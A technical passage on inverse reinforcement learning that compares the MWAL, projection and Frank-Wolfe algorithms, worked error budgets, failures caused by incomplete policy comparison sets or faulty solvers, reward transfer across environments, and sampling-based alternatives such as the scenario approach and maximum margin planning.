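| Feature 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Nobody has to write out the whole matrix, because the algorithm needs only one column per round, and reinforcement learning finds the right one.

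Syed and Schapire call their method MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It fixes the number of rounds T in advance, sets β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and gives every feature a weight of 1. Each round then does the following:

1. Divide the weights by their sum to get w, and find the best response to w.
2. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply feature i's weight by β raised to the power ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.

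After T rounds, the learner follows a mixed policy that draws each round's policy with probability 1/T. Since β is less than 1, the weights shift towards the features on which the latest policy does worst relative to the expert. Suppose only A, B and D were available in the example, T were 100, and the learner chose A when A and B tied in the first round. The weights would move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.493, 0.507), B would be the next best response, and the loop would alternate between A and B.

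For any weights, some policy leads the expert by at least v*, so the best responses lead by at least v* on average over the T rounds. The update in step 3 is a no-regret rule, which means that over many rounds the weight player keeps the average lead almost as small as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight would. The averaged policy must therefore lead by nearly v* or more under every fixed w, including the true one.

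For the learner's value to be at least the expert's value plus v* − ε, with high probability, Syed and Schapire prove that it is enough to have

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

and sufficient demonstrations. Here ε′ is ε/3 if planning, estimation and the features themselves add no further error.

This guarantee bounds the learner's value only from below. Matching feature expectations keeps the learner's value within ε of the expert's, so a poor expert yields a poor learner. In the game, v* is never negative and can be positive. With the expert who achieves only (0.4, 0.4), MWAL starts with equal weights, and E is the best response to them. E exceeds the expert by 0.2 on both features, so the weights stay equal and MWAL returns E in every round. The learner earns 0.6 under the true weights, whereas the max-margin loop reproduced the expert's 0.4.

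Syed and Schapire found the same thing in a small driving simulator. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both figures. MWAL's policy drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

The improvement depends on knowing in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire coded collisions so that a higher value meant fewer of them, and the game's weights cannot be negative, so with those features MWAL could never learn Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, in which the driver wants to hit cars. An analyst who is unsure of the signs can include each feature and its negation, plus a constant zero feature. This gives 2k + 1 features and forces v* to zero, so MWAL goes back to imitating the expert.

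### Millions of rounds on paper, thirty in the experiment

On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 cells, each with a feature marking whether the agent was in it. Each block had a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and they discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded blocks. The discount factor was 0.99, and each episode started in a cell chosen uniformly at random. The expert was optimal, and its feature expectations were known exactly.

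Take ε = 1 in this setting. The discounted sum of rewards can be at most 100, so this allows the learner to lose 1 per cent of the largest possible value. The ceilings are as follows:

| Source of the ceiling | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's proof, formula above | 8.56 million |
| MWAL, 64 features of known sign | 1.68 million |
| MWAL, 129 features to allow for either sign | 1.97 million |
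| Abbeel and Ng's proof, using the actual distance in each round | 640,000 |
| The same, using the actual spread of the block features | 20,000 |

The third row is the fair one to compare with the first, because Abbeel and Ng assume features between 0 and 1 and allow weights of either sign, while MWAL uses features between −1 and 1 and weights of known sign.

Abbeel and Ng plotted distances over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. They multiplied the distances by 1 − γ, which turns ε = 1 into 0.01, and the plot's vertical axis ends at 0.04. On that scale, even the ceiling in the last row guarantees a distance no better than about 0.25 after 30 rounds.

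Part of the gap arises because the formula applies the shrink factor for distance ε in every round, although progress is much faster while the distance is large. If we use the actual distance d instead, 1/d² rises by at least (1 − γ)²/k per round. This removes the logarithm and gives k/((1 − γ)²ε²), or 640,000, which is below MWAL's figure. With these constants, MWAL's figure, which grows with ln k rather than k, is smaller only above about 250 features.

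Another part comes from the proof's assumption that two policies can differ by the maximum of 100 on all 64 features, which puts them 800 apart. An agent can be in only one block at a time, so on this grid no two policies are more than 141 apart, and the upper bound drops to 20,000. The rest arises because the proof must cover every possible MDP, including one where the best response in every round only just matches the expert's reward and is otherwise as far from the expert as possible. Random moves and random starts keep policies on this grid much closer together than that.

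The experiment was also fairly easy, because on average only about six of the 64 blocks carried a reward, so the expert had few places worth visiting. Thirty rounds would not be enough for an expert who spread effort evenly over 64 features.

A further test on the same grids varied the number of expert trajectories, over 20 instances. The loop came close to the expert's performance with only a few. A learner that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more. Two other learners never reached the expert's level because they fitted a single rule to each block, which is too coarse. Giving the algorithm the list of blocks that carried rewards reduced the number of trajectories it needed.

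### Why the projection algorithm can crawl

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step, Frank-Wolfe computes the gradient, finds the point in the set that minimises the linear function with that gradient, and moves a fraction of the way there. In the projection algorithm, the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains all attainable feature expectations. The negative gradient at μ̄ is then μ_E − μ̄, which gives the projection algorithm's reward weights. Finding the minimising point is a reinforcement learning problem, and the best step length is the projection fraction. The only adjustment is to cap this fraction at 1 when an estimated μ_E lies outside the attainable set.

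Standard results for Frank-Wolfe then give the bound without the logarithm and show when the method is slow. *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (Pokutta, 2026) lists the known rates. If the target lies strictly inside the set, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. If it lies in the middle of a face, the squared distance after t steps can fall barely faster than 1/t, so reaching distance ε can take roughly 1/ε² steps. The target for an optimal expert is always on the boundary, and it is in the middle of a face when the expert is indifferent between several policies and varies between them.

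Suppose the expert in the example follows A half the time and E half the time, which gives (0.8, 0.3) and is optimal under weights (0.6, 0.4). The projection algorithm starts from B, finds A, and is then 0.071 from the expert. It then alternates between E and A, and the distance falls slowly, to 0.066 and then 0.062. It needs about 320 rounds to get within 0.01, even though it has found both policies needed for an exact match after two. B still has a probability of 0.25 in the running mixture after the first round, and each later round reduces that only slightly.

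The max-margin algorithm matches this expert exactly after two best responses because it considers every mixture of the policies it has stored. In optimisation this is the fully corrective version of Frank-Wolfe, which *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes as at least as good per step as the ordinary update. It requires solving a quadratic program in every round. *Efficient Quadratic Corrections for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025) develops corrective steps for objectives like this one and shows that corrective methods identify the correct face after finitely many steps, provided that every corner off that face scores strictly worse at the solution. This condition fails for an exact match on the boundary, because the final weights are zero and all policies tie, but it can hold when a noisy estimate of μ_E falls outside the attainable set.

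A simpler remedy is to replace the best step length with a fixed schedule such as 2/(t + 2). According to Pokutta, once the algorithm has settled on the right face, the squared distance then falls like 1/t², so reaching distance ε takes about 1/ε rounds instead of 1/ε².

Zahavy and colleagues use away steps. In each round the algorithm also looks for the stored policy that scores worst under the current weights, B in this case, and considers moving directly away from it. It takes whichever move promises the steeper improvement, and drops a policy when its probability reaches zero. The squared distance then falls at least as fast as exp(−ρt), with

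ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k).

C is the facial distance, the smallest distance between a face of the attainable region and the mixtures of the corners not on that face. The number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), whereas Zahavy and colleagues note that no-regret methods such as MWAL need at least on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

The logarithmic bound is not always smaller than the ordinary one. In the four-policy example, C, the distance from E to the line between A and B, is 0.141, and ρ is 0.00125. For a learner that starts from A, the logarithmic bound for reaching a distance of 0.1 is about 3,200 rounds, while the ordinary bound is 200. For a distance of 0.01, the logarithmic bound is smaller, at 6,800 rounds compared with 20,000. Zahavy and colleagues left open how to bound C from the parameters of the MDP, so an analyst cannot tell in advance at what distance the logarithmic bound becomes the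 smaller one.

In their experiments, with 10 runs each on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, Frank-Wolfe with away steps came closer to the expert than plain Frank-Wolfe. The advantage grew as they used more computation for reinforcement learning and for estimating feature expectations.

They also suggested replacing the attainable region with a slightly smaller, rounded set inside it, since Frank-Wolfe is faster on curved sets. *Lower Bounds for Frank-Wolfe on Strongly Convex Sets* (Halbey, Deza and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that, without further assumptions about where the target lies, the worst-case number of rounds on such a set still grows like 1/ε. That is slower growth than 1/ε² but much faster than logarithmic.

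## What errors does an incomplete set introduce?

Abbeel and Ng stopped their driving experiment after 30 rounds, so they compared the expert with almost none of the policies available to the car. Leaving out a policy also leaves out the inequality that requires the expert to do at least as well as that policy. A reward can then satisfy all the remaining inequalities even though a missing policy may beat the expert under it. This error matters more when the analyst wants to recover the reward than when the goal is only to imitate the expert, because a learner can match the expert perfectly with a wrong reward estimate.

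### Fewer policies, fewer constraints

Let C be the comparison set and Π the full policy set. C accepts the weights w if

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every π in C.

Feasible weights satisfy the same inequality for every π in Π. Since C is a subset of Π, they also satisfy it for every policy in C. If μ_E is exact, testing against C therefore never rejects a feasible reward, but it may accept infeasible ones. In the four-policy example, {A, D} left 7/24 of the square of possible weights and the full set left 2/24, so five sevenths of the weights that {A, D} accepts are infeasible.

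An incomplete set can also make the margin too large, but never too small, because adding policies never increases it. The largest margin is 0.6 with {A, D} and 0.141 with {A, B}. A large margin can mean that the expert clearly outperforms the alternatives, or just that the set lacks a strong competing policy.

The same structure appears in inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) describes each step of its algorithm as an inverse problem in which the decisions found so far replace the full set. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2020) calls this smaller problem a relaxation, the usual term for a problem with some constraints removed.

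A missing policy does little harm if the set already contains something close to it. Suppose every missing policy's feature expectations lie within a distance d of some mixture of the policies in C. Under any weights of length 1 or less that C accepts, the expert does at least as well as every such mixture. The best missing policy can then beat the expert by at most d, so the violation is at most d. This bound can be very loose. D is 0.707 away from the nearest mixture of A and B, yet leaving D out doesn't change which rewards are accepted. To use the bound, the analyst must also know where the missing policies lie.

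### One best response checks a reward against every policy

The violation under w is

v(w) = max over π in Π of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

Although the maximum runs over every policy, a single reinforcement learning run can bound it. Suppose the solver returns a policy π̂ whose value is within ε_P of the best possible:

max over π of w·μ(π) − ε_P ≤ w·μ(π̂) ≤ max over π of w·μ(π).

The right-hand inequality holds because π̂ is itself one of the policies. Write L = w·μ(π̂) − w·μ_E for the amount by which the returned policy beats the expert. Subtracting w·μ_E from all three parts and rearranging gives

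L ≤ v(w) ≤ L + ε_P.

If L is positive, π̂ proves that the reward is wrong. If L + ε_P is at or below a tolerance, the expert is optimal to within that tolerance, regardless of which policies the comparison set omits. If neither condition holds, the analyst needs a more accurate solver to decide.

Like the margin, the violation shrinks with the weights, so the test only means something if the weights have a fixed size.

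Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose rewards by minimising the violation. They show that if any permitted reward makes the expert optimal, the minimisers are exactly the permitted rewards that do so. Otherwise, the minimisers are the permitted rewards for which the expert is least suboptimal. Their version can also include an extra term, such as a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the optimal policy unique.

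*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) uses the test as a stopping rule. Its algorithm stops when solving the ordinary problem reveals no violated constraint, or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. If it stops at the iteration limit, the last estimate may still fail the test.

### When the solver misses B

All of this depends on ε_P being correct. If the max-margin loop starts from A again but the solver never finds B, the solver returns D in the first round and E, the best policy it can find, in the second.

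| Round | Comparison set | Weights | Margin | Policy returned | Apparent violation, L | Actual violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.555, 0.832) | 0.721 | D | −0.166 | 0.666 |
| 2 | A, D | (0, 1) | 0.6 | E | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | A, D, E | not unique | 0 | – | – | – |

The first mistake is detectable. The full policy set includes the expert's policy, so a true best response can never score below the expert. D scores 0.166 below the expert, so the solver missed the optimum by at least that much. The actual shortfall is 0.832, the difference between B's score and D's.

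The second mistake goes undetected because under (0, 1) the solver returns a policy that exactly ties with the expert. An analyst who trusts the solver to within 0.1 concludes that the violation is between 0 and 0.1, although B beats the expert by 0.4. Anyone who later plans with this reward and a working solver will get B, which is worth 0.5 under the true weights, compared with 0.6 for the expert.

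A correct solve in round 2 fixes the early mistake by adding B. The weights become (0.707, 0.707), the next best response is E, and the mistake has added one extra round. But a solver that misses B every time never produces the constraint that rules out (0, 1), so running it for longer does not help.

Another common stopping rule fails in the same way. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (2024) describes an earlier cutting-plane algorithm that stops when the solver returns a point the algorithm already has, because further iterations would remove no more candidate objectives. This rule is correct for an exact solver, but a faulty solver that returned D again in round 2 would stop the algorithm at weights (0, 1), where D scores 0.6 below the expert. Checking the returned policy's score, as well as whether the policy is new, would catch this error.

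*Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) studies a similar problem in structural support vector machines, which predict whole structures such as the segmentation of an image. Training these models involves searching for violated constraints, and exact search is often infeasible. An undergenerating method, such as greedy search, looks at only some of the candidates. An overgenerating method searches a relaxed set that contains all the real candidates and some impossible ones. For the one family of models they tested, overgenerating methods had theoretical advantages and were more robust in experiments.

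A solver that misses B undergenerates. An overgenerating comparison would include points that no policy can reach, so it would never accept a false reward because of a missing policy, but it might reject true ones. In the example, if the comparison included every pair of feature expectations between 0 and 1, the point (1, 1) would score higher than the expert whenever both weights are positive, and the comparison would reject every reward except zero. Finley and Joachims's result therefore doesn't settle which kind of error is preferable in IRL.

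### Errors in the expert's feature expectations

The analyst usually has to estimate μ_E from recordings. Unlike a missing policy, an error in this estimate can exclude the true reward as well as admit false ones.

Suppose the recordings give (0.65, 0.65) instead of (0.6, 0.6). With all four policies in the comparison, the feasible range for w₂/w₁ widens from 0.67–1.5 to 0.54–1.86. It then includes the weights (0.64, 0.36), under which A is better than the expert's policy. If the recordings give (0.55, 0.55) instead, E appears to beat the expert whenever the weights have a positive sum, and only the zero reward remains feasible. Adding policies to the comparison set does not correct either error.

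To include estimation error in the violation test, let ε_F be the largest error in any entry of the estimate of μ(π̂), and ε_E the largest error in any entry of the estimate of μ_E. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

L̂ − ε_F − ε_E ≤ v(w) ≤ L̂ + ε_F + ε_E + ε_P,

where L̂ is the estimated lead of π̂ over the expert. For weights in the ball ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the two estimation errors may count for up to √k times as much, which is a factor of 8 with 64 features. More simulation reduces ε_F, and more planning reduces ε_P. Reducing ε_E takes more demonstrations from the expert.

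Abbeel and Ng calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With features between 0 and 1, each entry of (1 − γ)μ_E also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true mean, says that the average over m independent trajectories misses by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The chance that any of the k entries misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the whole vector within a distance ε/2 of the truth, and leaves the other ε/2 for the loop's own error. For this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

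m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Syed and Schapire need only

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

without the factor k in front. Their weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the error in a policy's value is never larger than the largest error in a single feature expectation, and there is no need to control the length of the whole error vector. They believe that the same improvement applies to the projection algorithm. The quantity ε′ is smaller than ε because other errors use up part of the tolerance.

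### A budget for the errors

Syed and Schapire's theorem for MWAL, their game-based method, combines these errors in one formula. For the learner's value to fall short of the expert's value plus the game value by at most ε, it requires

ε′ ≤ (ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ))) / 3.

- ε_F is the largest error in any feature expectation of a policy that the solver returns. It counts twice because the estimates have to be accurate under two sets of weights, those that MWAL chooses and the true ones.
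- ε_P is the solver's shortfall from the best possible value. A solver that misses an important policy has a large ε_P, even if its own convergence measure looks good.
- ε_H is the error from cutting the expert's trajectories off after H steps. It is small enough if H ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))). It counts twice because it distorts both the game that MWAL plays and the final comparison with the expert.
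- ε_R is the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. An error of ε_R at every step can change a policy's value by ε_R/(1 − γ), and the comparison involves two policies.

The remainder after subtracting these terms is split into three equal shares. Two cover sampling error in μ_E, which enters twice for the same reason truncation error does. The third covers the error from stopping the game after a finite number of rounds.

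As an example, take γ = 0.99 and ε = 5, a loss of 5 per cent of the largest possible value.

| Error | Size | Multiplier | Part of the tolerance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature estimation, ε_F | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solver, ε_P | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Truncation, ε_H | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reward misspecification, ε_R | 0.005 | 200 | 1.0 |

The four errors add up to 2.5, half the tolerance, which leaves ε′ = 2.5/3, or about 0.83, instead of 1.67. The required numbers of rounds and trajectories both grow with 1/ε′², so halving ε′ quadruples both. With 64 features and δ = 0.05, the number of expert trajectories rises from about 57,000 to about 226,000, each roughly 600 steps long. For comparison, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 402,000 trajectories at ε = 5 with no other errors.

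Reward misspecification is the most dangerous entry because of its multiplier. If the features misstate the reward by 0.025 in even one state, the formula deducts the entire 5, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. More demonstrations or a better solver won't help. The formula may overstate the loss here, since it applies the worst state's error at every step even if both policies rarely visit that state.

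The trajectory counts are pessimistic too, since a few trajectories were enough in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld test. They are pessimistic partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for features that vary as much as their range permits, and because the theorem has to hold for every possible reward. But the test was also lenient, because it used the true reward to choose the best policy from the set the algorithm returned.

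The budget also assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch a method for estimating them from the expert's trajectories. Wherever the expert has rarely been, their model sends the learner to a dead state, so the solver considers only policies that stay where the expert has often been. With enough trajectories, this adds an error of order ε. But the number of trajectories they give as sufficient grows with the cube of the number of states, so it is too large to be useful for a grid with 16,384 cells.

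A discount factor below the expert's own often gives better results when demonstrations are scarce, according to Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even though the truncation term alone suggests that looking further ahead is always better. They attribute this to overfitting. They argue that fewer policies can be optimal when the learner looks less far ahead, so a small sample is less likely to single out the wrong one. Their bound is the sum of two errors. As the learner's discount factor increases, the error from limited data grows and the error from looking less far ahead than the expert shrinks.

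The bound is too loose for choosing a discount factor. If the true factor is 0.99 and the learner uses 0.95, the second error alone can reach 80 per cent of the largest possible loss. Xu and colleagues instead choose the factor by cross-validation, fitting on some of the demonstrations and testing on the rest, and their experiments on four tasks support the idea. A restricted set of policies can therefore help when data are scarce. However, they restrict the set deliberately and test the restriction on held-out demonstrations, whereas a solver that misses B by accident includes no such test.

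### A matched policy can hide a wrong reward

In the run where the solver always missed B, the comparison set came to include E. The learner could match the expert exactly by following E, even though the reward estimate (0, 1) produced E.

This is possible because the two goals depend on the comparison set in different ways. To check a match, the analyst measures the distance between μ_E and the feature expectations of the mixed policy. Policies outside the set do not enter this calculation, so a missing policy may prevent a good match but cannot make a bad match look good. If the solver in the example had found neither B nor E, the best mixture of A and D would have been (0.6, 0), worth 0.3 under the true weights, and the analyst would have seen the problem because the distance from the expert would have stayed at 0.6.

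To check a reward, the analyst must know whether any policy outperforms the expert under it. A policy missing from the set makes a bad estimate look good. Only the violation test can reveal this error, and only if the solver is as accurate as the analyst believes.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a guarantee for the violation itself. It considers K experts who share a reward but act in different environments. In each round, the algorithm solves for a near-optimal policy in every environment and then adjusts the reward to lower the total violation. It returns the average of its reward estimates, which works because the violation of an average reward is never more than the average violation. To get the violation below ε̂ in every environment with high probability, the algorithm needs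 on the order of K²/ε̂² rounds and a solver error of at most order ε̂/K. It also needs on the order of K/ε̂² trajectories from each expert, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When the dynamics change

A reward can pass the comparison with the full policy set in one environment and still lead to bad policies in another. Arora and Doshi's argument for transferring rewards between environments would hold if IRL recovered the true reward, but passing the comparison doesn't guarantee that it has.

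When the reward depends on the outcome of an action, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for each, so the expert's behaviour in this environment can't distinguish them. If the probability of X rises to 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward and still 0.5 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of models of behaviour, that a model that can't distinguish rewards of this kind can't guarantee the right optimal policies under any other transition probabilities.

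A second environment may help less than expected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, 0 and 1, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each starting state is equally likely. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The reward estimate is the true reward with its sign reversed.

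In the first environment every policy earns the same, so the violation is zero. In the second, without the original example's bonus for acting randomly and with β = 0.01, the violation is only 0.025, though values can be as high as 10. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept the reversed reward in both environments.

In a third environment, an agent in state 0 always moves to state 1, where it can choose to stay or leave. An agent following the true reward stays, which is worth 9.5 on average. An agent following the reversed reward leaves every time, which is worth 5. Perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour in the second environment would have ruled out the reversed reward, but a small error in that knowledge is enough to make the two rewards indistinguishable.

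The remedy is to observe the expert in environments that differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference by the angle between the sets of reward changes that the expert's behaviour can't reveal in each environment. Their bound on the loss in a new environment shrinks as the angle grows. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. As the wind got stronger, the angle grew, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged actions. They acknowledge that the constants in the bound tend to be large, so a useful guarantee may require a very small violation.

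Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the transfer failure directly. They generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each run used ten training environments with the same reward but different dynamics, and each method received 100 expert trajectories. They tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the worst loss relative to the optimal policy, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The environments in one type of training set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other type some were much more alike than others.

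| What the method learned from | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen to be informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses the classifier's output as a reward. The methods that learned from a single environment used one picked at random from the ten.

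With the same number of demonstrations, the reward learned from one environment did worse than copying the demonstrations on both types of training set. This contradicts the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for rewards learned in a single environment. Spreading the demonstrations over ten environments that differed to a similar degree reduced the worst loss by a factor of about six. When the training environments all revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on them.

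These MDPs were small enough to solve without approximation, so missing policies do not explain the failures. The losses come from rewards that fit the expert in the training environment but rank policies wrongly elsewhere. With an incomplete comparison set, all of those rewards would still fit, and others might too. Neither Villin and colleagues nor Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the comparison set, so their experiments do not show how much loss an incomplete set would add.

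Villin and colleagues also prove a two-part bound on the loss in a new environment. The first part shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second depends on features of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal. More demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce this second part, so the analyst has to add different environments. The expert need not be able to succeed in them. In a test with 100 random mazes, the selection rule often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert, which had a bonus for acting randomly, wandered evenly through the cells it could reach, which showed that they all had the same reward.

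## Are policies found by reinforcement learning better comparisons than random ones?

Finding each best response requires a reinforcement learning run, and a run that misses the best policy can fail to rule out a false reward. The IISc lecture suggests drawing policies at random as an alternative to generating them iteratively. This takes less computation, because each policy requires only a batch of simulations and no solver. But most random policies are poor, and the expert can easily outscore them even under a false reward.

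### How many random policies are enough?

The scenario approach is a way of solving convex optimisation problems with too many constraints to list. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, credit the approach to Calafiore and Campi and state its main theorem. Suppose a problem has d variables. The analyst draws N constraints independently from a fixed probability distribution and solves the problem with only those constraints. If

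N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β, a new constraint drawn from the same distribution has a chance of at most ε of being one that the solution violates.

The max-margin problem qualifies because it is convex. Its variables are the k weights and the margin t, so d is k + 1. With nine features, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 40 × (6.91 + 10), or 677 policies after rounding up. This result does not depend on the total number of states or policies.

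β is the risk of an unrepresentative sample, such as one that contains the same policy 677 times. Because β enters through a logarithm, reducing this risk costs little, and even β = 10⁻¹⁰ needs only 1,322 policies. Campi and colleagues also give a sharper condition, which requires the probability of fewer than d successes in N trials, each with success probability ε, to be at most β. With the original numbers, 447 policies satisfy it.

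The theorem does not cover the loop that generates best responses, because each new policy in the loop depends on the earlier ones. The loop relies on the violation test instead.

### The policies that 5 per cent leaves out

On the 5 by 5 grid with four actions, 5 per cent of the deterministic policies is about 5.6 × 10¹³ policies. If the analyst samples uniformly, the theorem allows that many to violate their constraints and does not limit how far any of them outperforms the expert.

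The policies that matter most are often the rarest. If moves always succeed, the shortest route between opposite corners of this grid takes eight steps, and a random policy follows a particular shortest route with probability 1/4⁸, or 1 in 65,536. Suppose a false reward can be ruled out only because it ranks one such route above the expert's. A sample of 677 random policies has about a 1 per cent chance of including that route. There are 70 shortest routes, and about half of such samples contain none of them. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, even without failed moves, the chance that a random policy takes any shortest route between opposite corners is about 1 in 10⁷⁸.

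This can also happen in the four-policy example. Suppose A and D are common, but only 1 policy in 10,000 behaves like B and another 1 in 10,000 like E. With two weights and a margin, d is 3, and the formula gives a sample size of 397 policies. About 92 per cent of samples this size contain neither B nor E, and nearly all of these contain both A and D. The max-margin weights are then (0, 1), the same false estimate as when the solver missed B. The theorem's guarantee still holds, because B and E make up only 0.02 per cent of the distribution. Computing a single best response to (0, 1) returns B, however rare it is.

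A better sampling distribution would help, but choosing one requires knowing which constraints are important. The same difficulty arises in approximate linear programming, which computes a value function from a linear program with one constraint per state-action pair. *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs* (2020) notes that sampling has a sharper guarantee if the distribution uses information from the optimal policy, which the analyst doesn't have. *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) reports that for other distributions, the error bound grows with their mismatch from the ideal one, which in general nobody controls.

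Random sampling can still provide a starting point that takes little computation. *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs* suggests starting constraint generation from the solution to the sampled constraints. In IRL, this would mean drawing some random policies, fitting the weights and then adding best responses.

### Sampling states and actions instead of policies

Random sampling gives a stronger guarantee when the analyst samples state-action pairs. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, do this for problems where states and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and forces. They work with costs, but the idea is the same for rewards. Alongside the reward R, their method fits a function u(s), an estimate of the best value attainable from state s. Define the slack of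 a state-action pair as

h(s, a) = u(s) − R(s, a) − γ · (average of u over the next state).

If h is never negative, no policy can earn more than the average of u over the starting states. If the expert's expected discounted sum of h is also zero, the expert earns exactly that much and is optimal. These conditions replace one inequality per policy with one per state-action pair, so a 5 by 5 grid with four actions needs 100 inequalities instead of about 10¹⁵.

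A continuous problem still has infinitely many pairs, so Kamoutsi and colleagues sample them. They also relax both conditions by a tolerance η, which the program makes as small as possible. If h is at least −η everywhere, the best policy can exceed the average of u by at most η/(1 − γ). If the expert's discounted sum of h is at most η, the expert falls short of that average by at most η. Together these limit the violation to

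η(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is 101η. An extra condition, that h integrates to 1 over all states and actions, rules out constant rewards.

Unlike the guarantee for sampled policies, this one limits the size of the violation, because rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly. If the inequality holds at a sampled pair, it nearly holds at pairs close to it. The sampling distribution must give every region some minimum probability, so that no pair is far from a sample.

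The number of samples needed to cover the whole space to within a tolerance η grows like (1/η)ᴰ, where D is the total number of state and action dimensions. In six dimensions, halving the tolerance multiplies the number by 64. Suppose that the chance of sampling within a distance r of any state-action pair is roughly r⁶ and that the samples must cover the space to within 0.1. The scenario formula then requires ε = 10⁻⁶, and a program with 20 features and a failure probability of 0.001 needs more than 50 million samples. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider the approach attractive for small and medium-sized problems.

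It has been suggested that sampling from the expert's occupancy measure might scale better, but this was left for future research. Such sampling would use evidence of good behaviour, which ordinary planning lacks. However, an expert who always takes the same action in a given state never produces the state-action pairs for the other actions there, and those pairs could reveal a better policy. The sample would therefore need to include some alternative actions as well.

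### Asking for a larger lead over more different policies

Ordinary best responses have a weakness of their own. Once the reward estimate makes the expert optimal, the best response can be the expert's own policy, even if a very different policy is almost as good. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, change both the constraints and the search to deal with this. The analyst chooses a loss L(π) that measures how much policy π differs from the expert's, and the constraint for π becomes

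w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π).

The expert must beat very different policies by a larger margin than similar ones. The variable ζ allows the expert to fall short of this margin. With one example, the simplest form of the method minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² + ζ, where λ sets how strongly it penalises large weights w. A simple loss for path planning counts the states that the planner visits but the expert did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed loss that accepts nearby paths.

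At each step, the method looks for the policy with the largest w·μ(π) + L(π). If the loss is a sum over state-action pairs, the analyst can add it to the reward and use an ordinary planner. Take the four-policy example at weights (0.707, 0.707), with a loss of 1 for any policy other than E:

| Policy | Value | Loss | Value plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.707 | 1 | 1.707 |
| B | 0.707 | 1 | 1.707 |
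| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E (expert) | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |

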